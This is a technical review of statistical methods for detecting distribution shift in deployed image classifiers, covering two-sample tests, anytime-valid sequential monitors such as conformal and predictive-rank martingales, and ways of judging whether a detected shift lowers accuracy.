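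Results on the two datasets also differed widely for other shifts. With 1,000 images, all three methods detected the combined shifts in 100% of runs on MNIST but in only about 60% on CIFAR-10. For rotation, translation and zoom, the median p-values of KS on pixels and MMD fell below 0.05 at 200 images when the whole window was affected and at 500 when half was. When only 10% was affected, no method's median p-value fell below 0.05 at any window size tested.

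Adversarial changes were the hardest to detect. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images, neither KS method detected any, and MMD detected them in 7% of runs (one in 15). Pullu and colleagues explain that such changes push images across the classifier's decision boundary while leaving the distribution of each pixel almost the same. In the original experiment, however, KS on softmax outputs detected 83% of adversarial cases across both datasets. The attack targets the classifier's outputs, so a test on those outputs is well suited to detecting it.

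Pullu and colleagues also added two methods that the original did not include. MMD with random Fourier features performed about as well as ordinary MMD, and its false alarm rate in 60 comparisons without a shift was compatible with 5%. The sliced Wasserstein distance with a fixed threshold of 0.05 gave false alarms in 50 to 100% of comparisons without a shift, depending on the window size. The same threshold gave about 10% false alarms on their e-commerce table, so a threshold that is tolerable on one kind of data can be useless on another.

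### Severity on CIFAR-10-C

Stein and de Frutos tested their sliced rank statistic on CIFAR-10-C, with clean CIFAR-10 test images as the reference. They corrupted every image in the window, used raw pixels, and set the significance level at 1%. They compared the statistic with MMD, a sliced distance based on optimal transport, Hotelling's $T^2$ and a classifier two-sample test (C2ST).

The power of the rank statistic rose with sample size, but the published curves average over corruption types and severities, so they don't show how many images it needs to detect, say, defocus blur at severity 2. As in the older benchmark, an average power of 50% could come from a test that always detects half of the corruptions and never detects the rest.

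Only the results for the classifier two-sample test (C2ST) are broken down by severity. With 100 images per sample, it detected snow more reliably at high severities, while JPEG compression and defocus blur remained harder to tell from clean images. This order is plausible because snow brightens large parts of a picture, whereas blur and compression mostly change fine detail. The blur in CIFAR-10-C is also very mild at the lower severities.

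The experiment used ten trials for each corruption and severity. Five detections in ten trials are compatible with a true power anywhere between about 20% and 80%, so only large differences between severities are informative. The 1% significance level also makes detection harder than in the experiments that used 5%. If the classifier trained on half of the images, leaving 100 for the test, it would need at least 63 correct answers to raise an alarm, compared with 59 at the 5% level.

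These results don't show whether blur is harder to detect than snow for other methods. C2ST can learn any feature that separates the samples, but 100 images of each kind may be too few for it to learn to recognize blur. A test on a fixed measure of sharpness would need no training and might detect blur more easily than snow.

### When only a few images change

*Half-KFN* (Wang, Xu and Tang, 2024) presents a test designed for windows in which 1 to 10% of the images have changed. For each reference image, the test finds the image whose softmax output differs most from its own, among all reference and window images with the same predicted class. The statistic is the share of these "farthest neighbours" that come from the window. With equal sample sizes and no shift, it should be about one half.

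Suppose the classifier labels four reference images as trucks, with confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, and four window images as trucks, with confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.60. The image at 0.60 is the farthest neighbour of all four reference images, so the statistic is 1. In a comparison of averages, the three normal window images would dilute the effect of the odd one.

One odd image is still weak evidence of a change. If nothing has changed, it is as likely to fall in the reference as in the window, so the permutation p-value in this example is 0.5. The evidence is stronger when odd images from many classes all fall in the window. If each of ten predicted classes had one such image and all ten were in the window, the p-value would be about 1 in 1,000.

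Wang and colleagues first tested half-KFN on simulated data with five variables and three classes. They added noise to 1% of the rows in the window, with a standard deviation of 20. Half-KFN with a permutation test detected the change in 12% of runs with 100 rows, 37% with 500 and 65% with 1,000, while MMD never detected it in more than 8%. However, all clean values lay between 1 and 11, so checking each row for values outside that range would have caught more than 99.9% of the noisy rows.

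The image experiments are a better guide. Wang and colleagues changed 25 images (5%) in a window of 500 and ran each test 100 times. The table gives the mean p-values, which should be about 0.5 when there is no shift.

| Dataset | Change | MMD | Half-KFN, permutation | Half-KFN, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Noise | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| MNIST | Rotation etc. | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
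| Fashion-MNIST | Noise | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Rotation etc. | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation etc. | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

All these tests used the same softmax outputs, so the difference between the MMD and permutation columns comes from the tests themselves. Half-KFN was clearly better on MNIST and somewhat better on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it was weak too, with a mean p-value of 0.40, which is close to what unchanged images would give.

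The last column is not a fair comparison at 500 images, because the resampling version can use up to 5,000 different window images. It draws ten samples of 500 from the full reference and window datasets and averages the ten statistics. The extra images probably explain much of its advantage. An operator with only 500 images could draw ten samples from those, but the samples would overlap heavily. The p-value formula treats the ten statistics as independent, so it would underestimate their variation and could cause extra false alarms.

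The weak result for noise on CIFAR-10 also shows the limits of softmax outputs. The noise had a standard deviation of 100, the same value as Rabanser and colleagues' large noise, and a person would easily notice it in each of the 25 images. A classifier's confidence on many of these images may still fall within its normal range, because it is also unsure about some clean CIFAR-10 photographs. A single-image check that measures how much neighbouring pixels differ would probably detect the noise without needing 500 images.

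### The cost of a more precise answer

Testing one corruption at five severities, three affected fractions and five window sizes would involve 75 combinations. Running each combination 1,000 times would take 75,000 tests and give every power estimate a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points.

This takes little compute for KS on softmax outputs, because the classifier has to process each image only once and the runs can reuse its outputs. At a hundredth of a second per test, the whole experiment would take about 13 minutes. With a test that trains for five minutes in every run, it would take 260 days on one machine. Researchers who study trained tests therefore have a practical reason to run only ten trials, but that reason doesn't apply to KS on stored outputs.

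## How can a monitor test a continuous stream without accumulating false alarms?

An operator who tests one window of images a day at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days, if the tests are independent ($1 - 0.95^{30} = 0.785$). Pooling the images into one growing window doesn't remove the problem. If the operator compares the window's mean brightness with a known clean mean ten times, at equal intervals as it grows, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is about 19%.

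A Bonferroni correction works if the operator knows the number of tests in advance. A monitor with no end date can instead use a stricter significance level each day. Testing at a level of $0.05/(k(k+1))$ on day $k$ keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 5% over any number of days, but the level on day 30 is only about 0.005%. Each window is also tested separately, so a faint fault that gives a p-value of 0.03 every day for a month never raises an alarm. Sequential tests avoid this problem by accumulating evidence from one image to the next.

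### Two goals for a monitor

One goal is a long *average run length*, which is the average time between false alarms. The daily 5% test has an average run length of 20 days. The other goal is a small probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. A monitor that meets this goal is *anytime-valid*.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) point out in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that a monitor with a finite average run length is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, because any chance of never raising one would make the average infinite. They also warn that the average can mislead. A monitor that raises a false alarm immediately in half of all runs and after 20,000 images in the other half has an average run length of about 10,000.

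The classic chart for the first goal is CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which Page introduced in 1954. If $x_t$ is an image's brightness in standard deviations above the known clean mean, a chart for upward shifts computes

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + x_t - 0.5)$$

and raises an alarm when $C_t$ reaches a threshold. Scores of 0.2, −1.0, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.6 give values of 0, 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.4. With a threshold of 5 and independent, bell-shaped scores, the chart raises a false alarm about every 930 images and detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 10. The reset to zero means that a long clean period doesn't slow it down.

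An average run length is a sensible target for a road camera, where a false alarm sends out a technician. A bound on the probability of ever raising a false alarm suits a monitor whose alarm takes a diagnostic system out of service. This bound applies to each monitor separately, so a company with 100 cameras, each monitored at the 5% level, should still expect up to five of them to raise a false alarm at some point.

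### Testing by betting

Anytime-valid monitors usually track the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets that the images have changed. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses each bet before the next image arrives. The image then determines a factor that multiplies the wealth. This factor is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if nothing has changed. The wealth is then a *test martingale*, or strictly a supermartingale if some bets are unfavourable. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 at the 5% level.

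By *Ville's inequality*, if nothing has changed, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. To see why, take $\alpha = 0.05$ and suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. None of the bets is favourable, so the average final wealth can't exceed 1. If more than 5% of runs reached 20, those runs alone would push the average above 1. The bound holds however the gambler chooses the bets, as long as each choice uses only earlier images. A poor betting strategy therefore delays detection but doesn't cause extra false alarms.

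### A conformal test martingale, step by step

To offer fair bets, the monitor needs a quantity whose distribution it knows when nothing has changed. A *conformal test martingale* uses ranks. It reduces each image to one score and computes the score's *placement* among all earlier ones:

$$u_t = \frac{\text{number of earlier scores below the new one} + V_t}{\text{number of earlier scores} + 1},$$

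where $V_t$ is a random number between 0 and 1. (Ties need a small adjustment.) If the scores are exchangeable, the placements are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. Their average is 0.5, so a factor of $1 + \eta_t(u_t - 0.5)$ is fair for any bet $\eta_t$ between −2 and 2. A positive bet wins when scores rise and a negative one when they fall.

Suppose the reference scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a fogged camera then produces scores of 7, 5, 8 and 6. The gambler always bets $\eta = 2$, so each factor is $2u_t$. The table sets every $V_t$ to 0.5 for simplicity.

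| Score | Earlier scores below it | Placement | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 of 4 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.75 | 2.70 |
| 8 | 6 of 6 | 0.93 | 5.01 |
| 6 | 5 of 7 | 0.69 | 6.89 |

Each foggy image joins the comparison set, so the next one gets a lower placement, and the evidence of a shift weakens even though the fog continues. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) calls this *test-time contamination*. If the monitor starts with 100 clean scores and every foggy image scores above all of them, the average placement falls to 0.75 after 100 foggy images and to 0.55 after 900.

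Contamination is worst when the shift comes early. If the camera was already foggy when the monitor started and there are no earlier clean images, all the scores follow one distribution and the wealth does not tend to grow. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) ran 50 conformal martingales on a simulated label shift that cut accuracy by more than 10%. Only a small fraction detected the shift, even with some unshifted data first.

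### Betting against a fixed reference

The guarantee breaks if the monitor ranks every new image against the original reference sample and never adds to it. In the example, all four placements would then be 0.90 and the wealth would reach 10.5 instead of 6.89. But if the four reference images happen to be darker than usual, most clean images will look bright by comparison for as long as the monitor runs. A gambler who adapts the bets will eventually profit from this error. When Shaer and colleagues simulated this version, it raised too many false alarms, especially with small reference samples.

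Their solution, the *conditional conformal test martingale*, charges a fee for the possible error. Let $\hat u_t$ be the share of reference scores at or below the new score. The factor is

$$1 + \eta_t(\hat u_t - 0.5) - |\eta_t|\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the size of the reference sample. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the reference sample's cumulative curve lies within $\epsilon$ of the true one everywhere, and no bet is then favourable on clean images. The wealth grows steadily only if the average placement differs from 0.5 by more than $\epsilon$.

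The correction for a finite reference sample becomes prohibitive when the sample is small. With $\delta = 0.05$, it is 0.04 for 1,000 images and 0.30 for 20. A shift of half a standard deviation in a normally distributed score moves the average placement from 0.5 to 0.64, so the method typically needs about 97 reference images before any bet on that shift adds evidence. Shaer and colleagues report an advantage over the standard martingale for reasonably large reference samples, such as those with more than 500 images.

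### The predictive rank law

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, replace the fee with an exact calculation. The $n$ reference scores divide the scale into $n+1$ gaps. If nothing has changed, the probability that the next image falls into gap $j$, given where the earlier ones fell, is

$$\pi_{t,j} = \frac{1 + N_{t-1,j}}{n+t},$$

where $N_{t-1,j}$ is the number of earlier stream images in that gap. At first every gap is equally likely. Nobody knows how wide the gaps really are, but a gap that has already caught several images is probably wide, so it is more likely to catch the next one.

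With four reference scores, the first image scores above all of them with probability 1/5. If it does, the second also does with probability 2/6, then the third with 3/7 and the fourth with 4/8. The product is 1/70, which matches the permutation test on the same eight brightness scores, where one of the 70 splits puts all the bright images in the window. Treating the four ranks as independent would give $1/5^4 = 1/625$, which overstates the evidence about ninefold.

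Before an image arrives, the gambler can assign any probabilities $q_j$ to the gaps. The wealth is then multiplied by $q_j/\pi_{t,j}$ for the gap where the image lands. This factor averages exactly 1 if nothing has changed. Kuang and Xia's *order* version uses a factor of $1 + \lambda_t Z_t$, where $Z_t$ is the image's placement in the fixed reference minus the placement predicted by the rank law. An updating rule raises the bet $\lambda_t$ in whichever direction has been increasing the wealth.

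Dilution still affects this method. In the example, the predicted placement rises as foggy images accumulate, so $Z_t$ falls from 0.50 to 0.42, 0.36 and 0.31. In general, the average payoff shrinks in proportion to $(n+1)/(n+t)$, almost the same rate as the standard martingale's $n/(n+t)$. The method's advantage is that it has less noise, because foggy images that all score above the reference get the same placement, while in the standard version their order among themselves adds random variation.

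An order-based bet also misses changes that cancel out. If a camera's exposure swings between too dark and too bright, high and low placements balance and the average stays at 0.5. Kuang and Xia's *dispersion* version bets on the distance from the middle, $|2u-1|$. In a test with 1,000 reference scores and a stream whose standard deviation was 1.5 times as large, the dispersion version detected nearly every shift within 1,000 observations. The order version, the standard martingale and the conditional one detected almost none. An operator can split the starting wealth equally between the order and dispersion versions and sum their wealth, which keeps the guarantee and never yields less than half of the better version's wealth.

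### Late shifts

A gambler also loses money before a shift occurs. With a constant bet of $\eta = 0.5$ on a standard martingale, the logarithm of the wealth falls by about 0.0106 per image if nothing has changed, or 42 over 4,000 clean images. After a shift, the wealth can grow by at most 25% per image, so the monitor needs at least 190 images to get back to 1 and another 14 to reach 20. Doubling the clean period doubles the recovery time. An adaptive gambler keeps the bets near zero while nothing changes, but needs time to increase them after a shift.

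*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) solves this by dividing the starting wealth among many gamblers, one for each possible start time. Each gambler holds its share as cash until its start time, then places the same penalised bets as in the conditional martingale. The shares are set so that after $t$ images, the gamblers still waiting together hold $1/\log_2(t+2)$ of the starting wealth, which falls from all of it at the start to about 8% after 4,000 images.

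The shares add up to 1, so the total is still a valid wealth process. They shrink about as slowly as they can while still adding up to 1. Each gambler spreads the money over all constant bets, a strategy called a *universal portfolio*, so the winning bets automatically hold more of it. This leaves $\alpha$ and $\delta$ as the only tuning parameters from the earlier method.

After 4,000 clean images, the next gambler starts with about 1/400,000 of the original wealth, but wealth grows exponentially after a shift. At a gain of 20% per image, this gambler alone would bring the wealth to 20 within 88 images. A gambler starting after 8,000 clean images would need 92.

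The method is computationally demanding. The memory required by Liu, Prinster and Orabona's fast version grows with the square of the stream's length. It needs 7.8 gigabytes for 12,000 images, and a machine with 32 gigabytes can handle roughly 20,000. A hospital scanner might take years to produce that many images, but a video camera could do so in an hour.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also use restarts, but with a growing reference instead of a fixed one. If the shares of initial wealth given to each start time add up to 1, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays bounded. If every start time gets a full unit of wealth, the same calculation controls the average run length, as in CUSUM. In one simulation, their restarted monitor detected the shift about 350 times as fast as a standard martingale after the longest clean period. This comparison favors the restarted monitor, because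 both methods used a fixed and very aggressive bet that typically loses about 65% of the wealth on each clean image.

### Why the delay must grow

Any anytime-valid monitor must sacrifice some detection speed. Suppose a monitor has an 80% chance of detecting a shift within $d$ images, whenever the shift occurs between image 8,000 and image 16,000. This period contains $8000/d$ separate stretches of $d$ images. Their false alarm probabilities can add up to at most 5%, so at least one stretch has a false alarm probability of no more than $0.05\,d/8000$. In that stretch, the monitor must reach 80% power at a far stricter level than 5%, using only $d$ images from after the shift.

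For an upward shift of one standard deviation, a test that knows both distributions needs 7 images at the plain 5% level. Under the argument above, it needs 21. If the shift begins after 8 million clean images instead, it needs 35. The number of extra images grows with the logarithm of the shift time because each additional image multiplies the evidence. Liu, Prinster and Orabona prove this for expected delays in general and show that their own method's delay grows at the same logarithmic rate. CUSUM avoids this growth because it allows false alarms to keep occurring.

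### Which false-alarm guarantee is attainable?

Shaer and colleagues guarantee that the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\alpha$ for at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of possible reference samples. Kuang and Xia guarantee that this probability is at most $\alpha$ on average over all possible reference samples. They argue that the earlier guarantee is weaker than it appears.

Kuang and Xia first point out that if the remaining share $\delta$ of reference samples always led to false alarms, the overall false alarm probability could be as high as $\alpha(1-\delta) + \delta$. With the values that Shaer and colleagues used in simulations, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this is 14.5%. Liu, Prinster and Orabona state the same bound for their own method. Kuang and Xia also construct a case where the false alarm probability is at least 1.22% at a nominal level of 1%. No operator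 would choose its settings, five reference images and $\delta = 0.9$, but it proves that the probability can exceed the nominal level.

Tied scores are a more practical problem. Kuang and Xia tested the published code on a stream of zeros and ones, with both values equally common in the reference data and the stream. It raised a false alarm in all 5,000 runs, because counting reference scores "at or below" the new one gives an average placement of 0.75, rather than the 0.5 expected with continuous scores. This doesn't contradict the theory, which assumes continuous scores, but an operator who monitored predicted classes or coarsely rounded scores would have the same problem. Breaking ties at random would fix it.

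Kuang and Xia also prove that a stricter guarantee would make a monitor useless. If its false alarm probability must stay at or below $\alpha$ for every reference sample and every clean distribution, its chance of detecting any shift is also at most $\alpha$. Any particular set of 20 clear images could, in principle, have come from a camera that nearly always takes foggy ones, so a monitor with this guarantee can't treat a foggy stream as evidence of change. The theorem doesn't contradict Shaer and colleagues, who exempt a share $\delta$ of reference samples to avoid this requirement.

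A conditional guarantee, which applies to the particular reference sample in use, is useful for an operator with one camera who may keep the same sample for years. An average guarantee of 5% would permit a method that always raises a false alarm for one reference sample in twenty and never for the others, and this operator couldn't tell which kind of sample they had. For a company with a separate reference sample for each of 1,000 cameras, the average is what matters. The conditional method can also provide an average guarantee of 5%, for example with $\delta = 0.025$ and an alarm threshold of 39 instead of 20, but this slows detection.

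In simulations with continuous scores, the disputed point made little difference to false alarms. Kuang and Xia ran 10,000 clean streams of 20,000 observations for each of several reference sizes, and no method's false alarm rate exceeded 5%. In 300 streams of clean ImageNet photographs, Liu, Prinster and Orabona recorded no false alarms for the conditional martingale and one for the restarting portfolio.

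### Delays on CIFAR-10-C

Kuang and Xia tested the methods on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, using the entropy of a ResNet-20's class probabilities as the score. Each trial had 20, 30 or 50 clean reference images, followed immediately by a stream of 5,000 other photographs, all with the same corruption at severity 5. The 15 corruptions and ten random selections of images gave 150 trials for each reference size. The table shows how many images each method needed to detect the shift in 80% of the trials.

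| Reference images | Order ranks | Order and dispersion | Standard martingale | Conditional martingale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 40 | 176 | not within 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 28 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 26 | 40 | 94 |

With 20 reference images, the deduction is 0.30, so the wealth grows steadily only if the average foggy or noisy image has higher entropy than about 80% of the clean ones. Few corruptions raise entropy that much, which explains the last column.

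The experiment favors the new method because the reference samples are far smaller than Shaer and colleagues recommend for their method, and because the shift starts at the first image, which is the worst case for a growing reference. The betting limits also let the order version gain up to 50% per image but the standard martingale only 25%, which probably accounts for part of the order version's lead. The 80% figures pool all 15 corruptions, so they don't rule out that the method rarely detected a few of them.

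Kuang and Xia also tested severities 1 to 4, but published only detection curves for them, not a table of delays. The severity-5 numbers shouldn't serve as estimates for milder corruption, which changes a classifier's entropy less.

### Delays on ImageNet-C after a long clean period

Liu, Prinster and Orabona placed up to 8,000 clean photographs before severity-5 corrupted images from ImageNet-C and used the entropy of a ViT-B/16 classifier's predictions as the score. The table gives the median number of corrupted images before the alarm, over 150 runs.

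| Reference images | Clean images before the shift | Restarting portfolio | Conditional martingale | Standard martingale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 30 | 83 | 93 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 90.5 | 130.5 | 80.5 |
| 100 | 8,000 | 114.5 | 388 | 250.5 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 17 | 67 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 42 | 84.5 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 50.5 | 244.5 | 264 |

In the rows with no clean images, the older methods look slow mainly because both placed no bets on roughly the first 50 images. After 8,000 clean images this warm-up no longer matters, and with 1,000 reference images the restarting portfolio was about five times as fast as either. Its delay ranged from 31 images for weather corruptions to 130.5 for the digital group, which includes JPEG compression and pixelation.

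When the initial reference set had only 100 images, the standard martingale benefited from adding images to it as the stream continued. After 8,000 clean images, it detected every corruption within 2,000 images, while the restarting portfolio missed 8% of them. For digital corruptions, the standard martingale's median delay was 383.5 images, against 1,064.5 for the restarting portfolio. The standard martingale had gained thousands of reference images from the clean stream, while the other two methods were still penalized for having a sample of only 100. Corrupted images that enter the reference set matter less when clean images greatly outnumber them.

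Neither paper compares the restarting portfolio with predictive ranks, but both report results for a simulated shift of two standard deviations with 1,000 reference scores. When the shift came after 4,000 clean scores, the order version took 113 observations to reach 80% detection, and the restarting portfolio had a median delay of 30. These measures differ, but the conditional martingale had similar results on both (147 and 122), which suggests that the restarting portfolio is much faster for late shifts. For an immediate shift, the order version took 11 observations and the restarting portfolio 12. Predictive ranks look like the better choice for a small reference sample and an early fault, and the restarting portfolio for a large sample and a long clean period. Splitting the wealth among start times would also be valid with predictive ranks and might combine the two advantages.

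### The limit set by the reference sample

An unlimited stream can't make up for a small reference sample. Kuang and Xia prove this for every *distribution-free* monitor, meaning one whose false alarm guarantee holds whatever the clean distribution is. Suppose the shift is there from the first image. With enough images, the monitor learns the stream's distribution exactly, but it still has only $n$ images from the old one. It must decide whether those $n$ images could have come from the stream's distribution too, and it can't do this better than the best ordinary test on $n$ images. For a bell-shaped score that moves by $d$ standard deviations, the probability of ever detecting the shift is therefore at most

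$$\Phi\left(d\sqrt{n} - 1.645\right)$$

at the 5% level. With 20 reference scores and a shift of half a standard deviation, the bracket is $0.5 \times 4.47 - 1.645 = 0.59$, which gives 72%.

| Reference images | Highest possible detection, shift of 0.5 | Shift of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 72% | 23% |
| 50 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 64% |
| 500 | practically 100% | 99.8% |

The test on means had a lower ceiling of 61% with 20 reference images because it covered shifts in both directions. In a continuous stream, the direction of the shift eventually becomes clear from the data.

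A monitor with 20 reference images can detect severe corruptions quickly but still miss most mild ones, however long it runs. Collecting a few hundred clean images before deployment mostly removes this limit. Clean images that arrive after deployment but before a shift also help the monitor detect more mild corruptions, provided it uses them to refine its estimate of what clean images look like.

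All these guarantees assume that images are independent or at least exchangeable when nothing has changed, which neighbouring video frames are not.

### Sequential classifier tests

The rank methods need a score chosen in advance, whereas a sequential version of the classifier two-sample test (C2ST) learns to distinguish the stream from the reference as images arrive. At each step, a coin toss decides which of the two sources supplies the next image. A classifier trained only on the earlier images assigns probability $f$ to the correct source, and the test multiplies its wealth by $2f$. If the stream has not changed, the image contains no information about the coin toss, so the average factor is 1 even if the classifier has badly overfitted.

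If the classifier always gives one source or the other a probability of 60% and is right 60% of the time, the wealth is multiplied by 1.2 when the classifier is right and by 0.8 when it is wrong. The wealth then typically reaches 20 after about 150 images, half of them from the stream. The fixed-size test needs about the same number of held-out images, plus separate images for training.

*Advanced Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to label-efficient two-sample tests, describes a sequential test by Lhéritier and Cazals whose p-value stays valid no matter when the analyst stops. *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2022) gives a similar guarantee for classifier two-sample tests, and *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) treats betting as a general way to construct such tests. For a camera, the main obstacle is the supply of reference images.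 Each can be used only once, so 1,000 of them last for about 1,000 images from the stream, and the classifier learns little from the first few dozen.

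## Does a detected shift mean the model has become less accurate?

An alarm from a shift test is evidence that the images have changed, but the model may classify the new images just as accurately as the old ones. A shift is *harmful* if it lowers the deployed model's accuracy by more than a tolerance the operator has chosen. Tests often detect harmless shifts and can miss harmful ones.

### Harmless alarms and missed harm

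Rabanser and colleagues judged the difference they had detected between MNIST's training and test sets to be harmless, even though the p-value for the sixes was tiny. They found a clearer case of a harmless shift in COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects taken from all sides. The reference sample contained views from 0 to 175 degrees, and the window contained those from 180 to 355 degrees. The tests detected a shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. When they mixed all the angles in both samples, the tests detected no shift.

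A model can also become less accurate when no shift is detected. In tests by the creators of CIFAR-10.1, a domain classifier could not tell the dataset from CIFAR-10, yet image classifiers were typically 4 to 10 percentage points less accurate on it. Adversarial changes are a more extreme example.

The reason for both outcomes is visible in a formula. Let $a(x)$ be the probability that the deployed model classifies image $x$ correctly. Under covariate shift, $a(x)$ stays the same, so the change in accuracy is

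$$\int a(x)\,\big(q(x) - p(x)\big)\,dx.$$

A two-sample test checks for any difference between $q$ and $p$. Accuracy falls only if images with low $a(x)$ have become more common. If the model were 95% accurate on every kind of image, no covariate shift could change its accuracy.

The formula also implies that a harmful covariate shift is detectable in principle. If accuracy falls by 10 points, an ideal domain classifier could tell old images from new ones at least 55% of the time. By the power formula for the classifier two-sample test, about 620 held-out images would then give 80% power. Real domain classifiers can perform worse than the ideal one, as the CIFAR-10.1 result shows.

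### Why unlabelled images don't reveal accuracy

Suppose the operator of the junction camera has measured accuracy separately on clear images and on images with light fog, and then thick fog appears for the first time.

| Condition | Share of reference | Accuracy | Share of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 95% | 40% |
| Light fog | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Thick fog | 0% | Unknown | 20% |

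The model's accuracy on the reference data was 92.5%. In deployment, clear and lightly fogged images that the model classifies correctly make up 66% of all images. Correct classifications of images with thick fog add between 0 and 20 points, so overall accuracy is between 66% and 86%. More unlabelled images of thick fog would not narrow this range.

For conditions that the reference covers, the calculation amounts to weighting each labelled reference image by $q(x)/p(x)$. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* notes that guarantees for methods that use such weights typically become vacuous when the reference doesn't cover the deployment images. The weights also help only if $p(y \mid x)$ has stayed the same, which unlabelled images can't confirm. An operator must therefore either collect labels or assume something about the model's behaviour on unfamiliar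 images.

### Tracking errors with some labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas propose a monitor that uses labels for at least some deployment images, though the labels can arrive late.

1. Use labelled reference images to compute an upper confidence bound $U$ on the old error rate.
2. As labels arrive from deployment, update a lower confidence bound $L_t$ on the average error rate so far. This bound must hold at all times at once.
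3. Raise an alarm when $L_t > U + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance.

If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. A false alarm is one raised when the average error rate has not risen by more than the tolerance. The guarantee doesn't assume covariate shift, so the monitor can also detect harm from a new labelling rule. But the labelled images must be representative. A clinic that obtains biopsy results only for suspicious lesions would measure the wrong error rate.

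The number of labels needed depends strongly on the method used to calculate the bounds. Suppose the model made 50 errors on 1,000 reference images and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality, a simple bound that ignores how much the errors vary, gives $U = 9.3\%$, so $L_t$ must exceed 14.3%. If the true error rate rises to 15%, a single check with the same inequality typically needs about 37,000 labels. A variance-adaptive bound, which accounts for the low variance of rare errors, gives a $U$ of about 6.5% and reduces the requirement to roughly 400 labels. Bounds that hold at all times need more labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend variance-adaptive bounds.

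Averaging over the whole stream also delays the alarm. If the error rate is 5% for 10,000 labelled images and then jumps to 25%, the running average takes another 3,333 labelled images to reach 10%. Starting a new test at every time point avoids this delay, but the monitor then limits how often false alarms occur instead of the chance of ever having one.

Operators may need fewer labels if they choose which images to label. Rabanser and colleagues label the images that a domain classifier most confidently assigns to the window, then check the deployed model's answers on them. They report that labeling 0.1% to 1% of the images, or 10 to 100 out of 10,000, gave a good approximation of the model's accuracy. With ten labels, however, the standard error can be as large as 16 percentage points.

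Using only the top-ranked images also biases the accuracy estimate. If fog affects 10% of the images and the model is 50% accurate on those and 95% accurate on the rest, its overall accuracy is 90.5%. An estimate from the top-ranked images would be 50%. That figure helps in deciding whether the fog is dangerous, but it greatly overstates the average loss of accuracy.

### Detectron: can other models disagree?

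*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) describes Detectron, a method that needs no deployment labels. Detectron trains new classifiers to agree with the deployed one on reference data and disagree with it on the window of deployment data.

Disagreement is difficult to produce if the window resembles the reference, because changing the answer for a truck in the window tends to change the answers for similar trucks in the reference. It is easy if the window contains unfamiliar images, because the reference data barely constrain the answers for them. To find out how much disagreement is normal, the method repeats the training with held-out reference images in place of the window. An unusually high disagreement rate on the window counts as evidence of a harmful shift.

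Ginsberg and colleagues tested windows of only 10, 20 and 50 images. CIFAR-10.1 was one of their subtle but harmful shifts, and black box shift detection almost missed it. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (Saragih, Cao and Balaji, 2025) describes Detectron as performing best with fewer than 100 images.

These windows are very small for measuring accuracy, even with labels. The table assumes that someone labels every image in the window and that the error rate has risen from a known 5% to 15%.

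| Images | Errors needed for an alarm at the 5% level | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 18% |
| 20 | 4 | 35% |
| 50 | 6 | 78% |

A method that detects this shift more often must be using information beyond the number of errors. A Detectron alarm on 20 images is therefore better evidence that the images differ from the training data than that the model's accuracy has already fallen.

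Treating the alarm as a sign of lower accuracy assumes that the deployed model tends to be wrong where other models can disagree with it. That assumption can lead to a false alarm, because the model may happen to classify the unfamiliar images correctly. The test can also miss a real loss of accuracy if every classifier that fits the reference data makes the same mistake on the window.

Detectron also takes a lot of compute, because it trains classifiers for both the window and the comparison runs. Saragih and colleagues instead built a generative model that produces neural network weights. They report that their approach detected harmful covariate shift better than the closest comparable baseline.

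### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A classifier is *calibrated* if it is right on 80% of the images it classifies with 80% confidence, and likewise at every other confidence level. Its average confidence then equals its accuracy, so an operator could estimate accuracy without labels.

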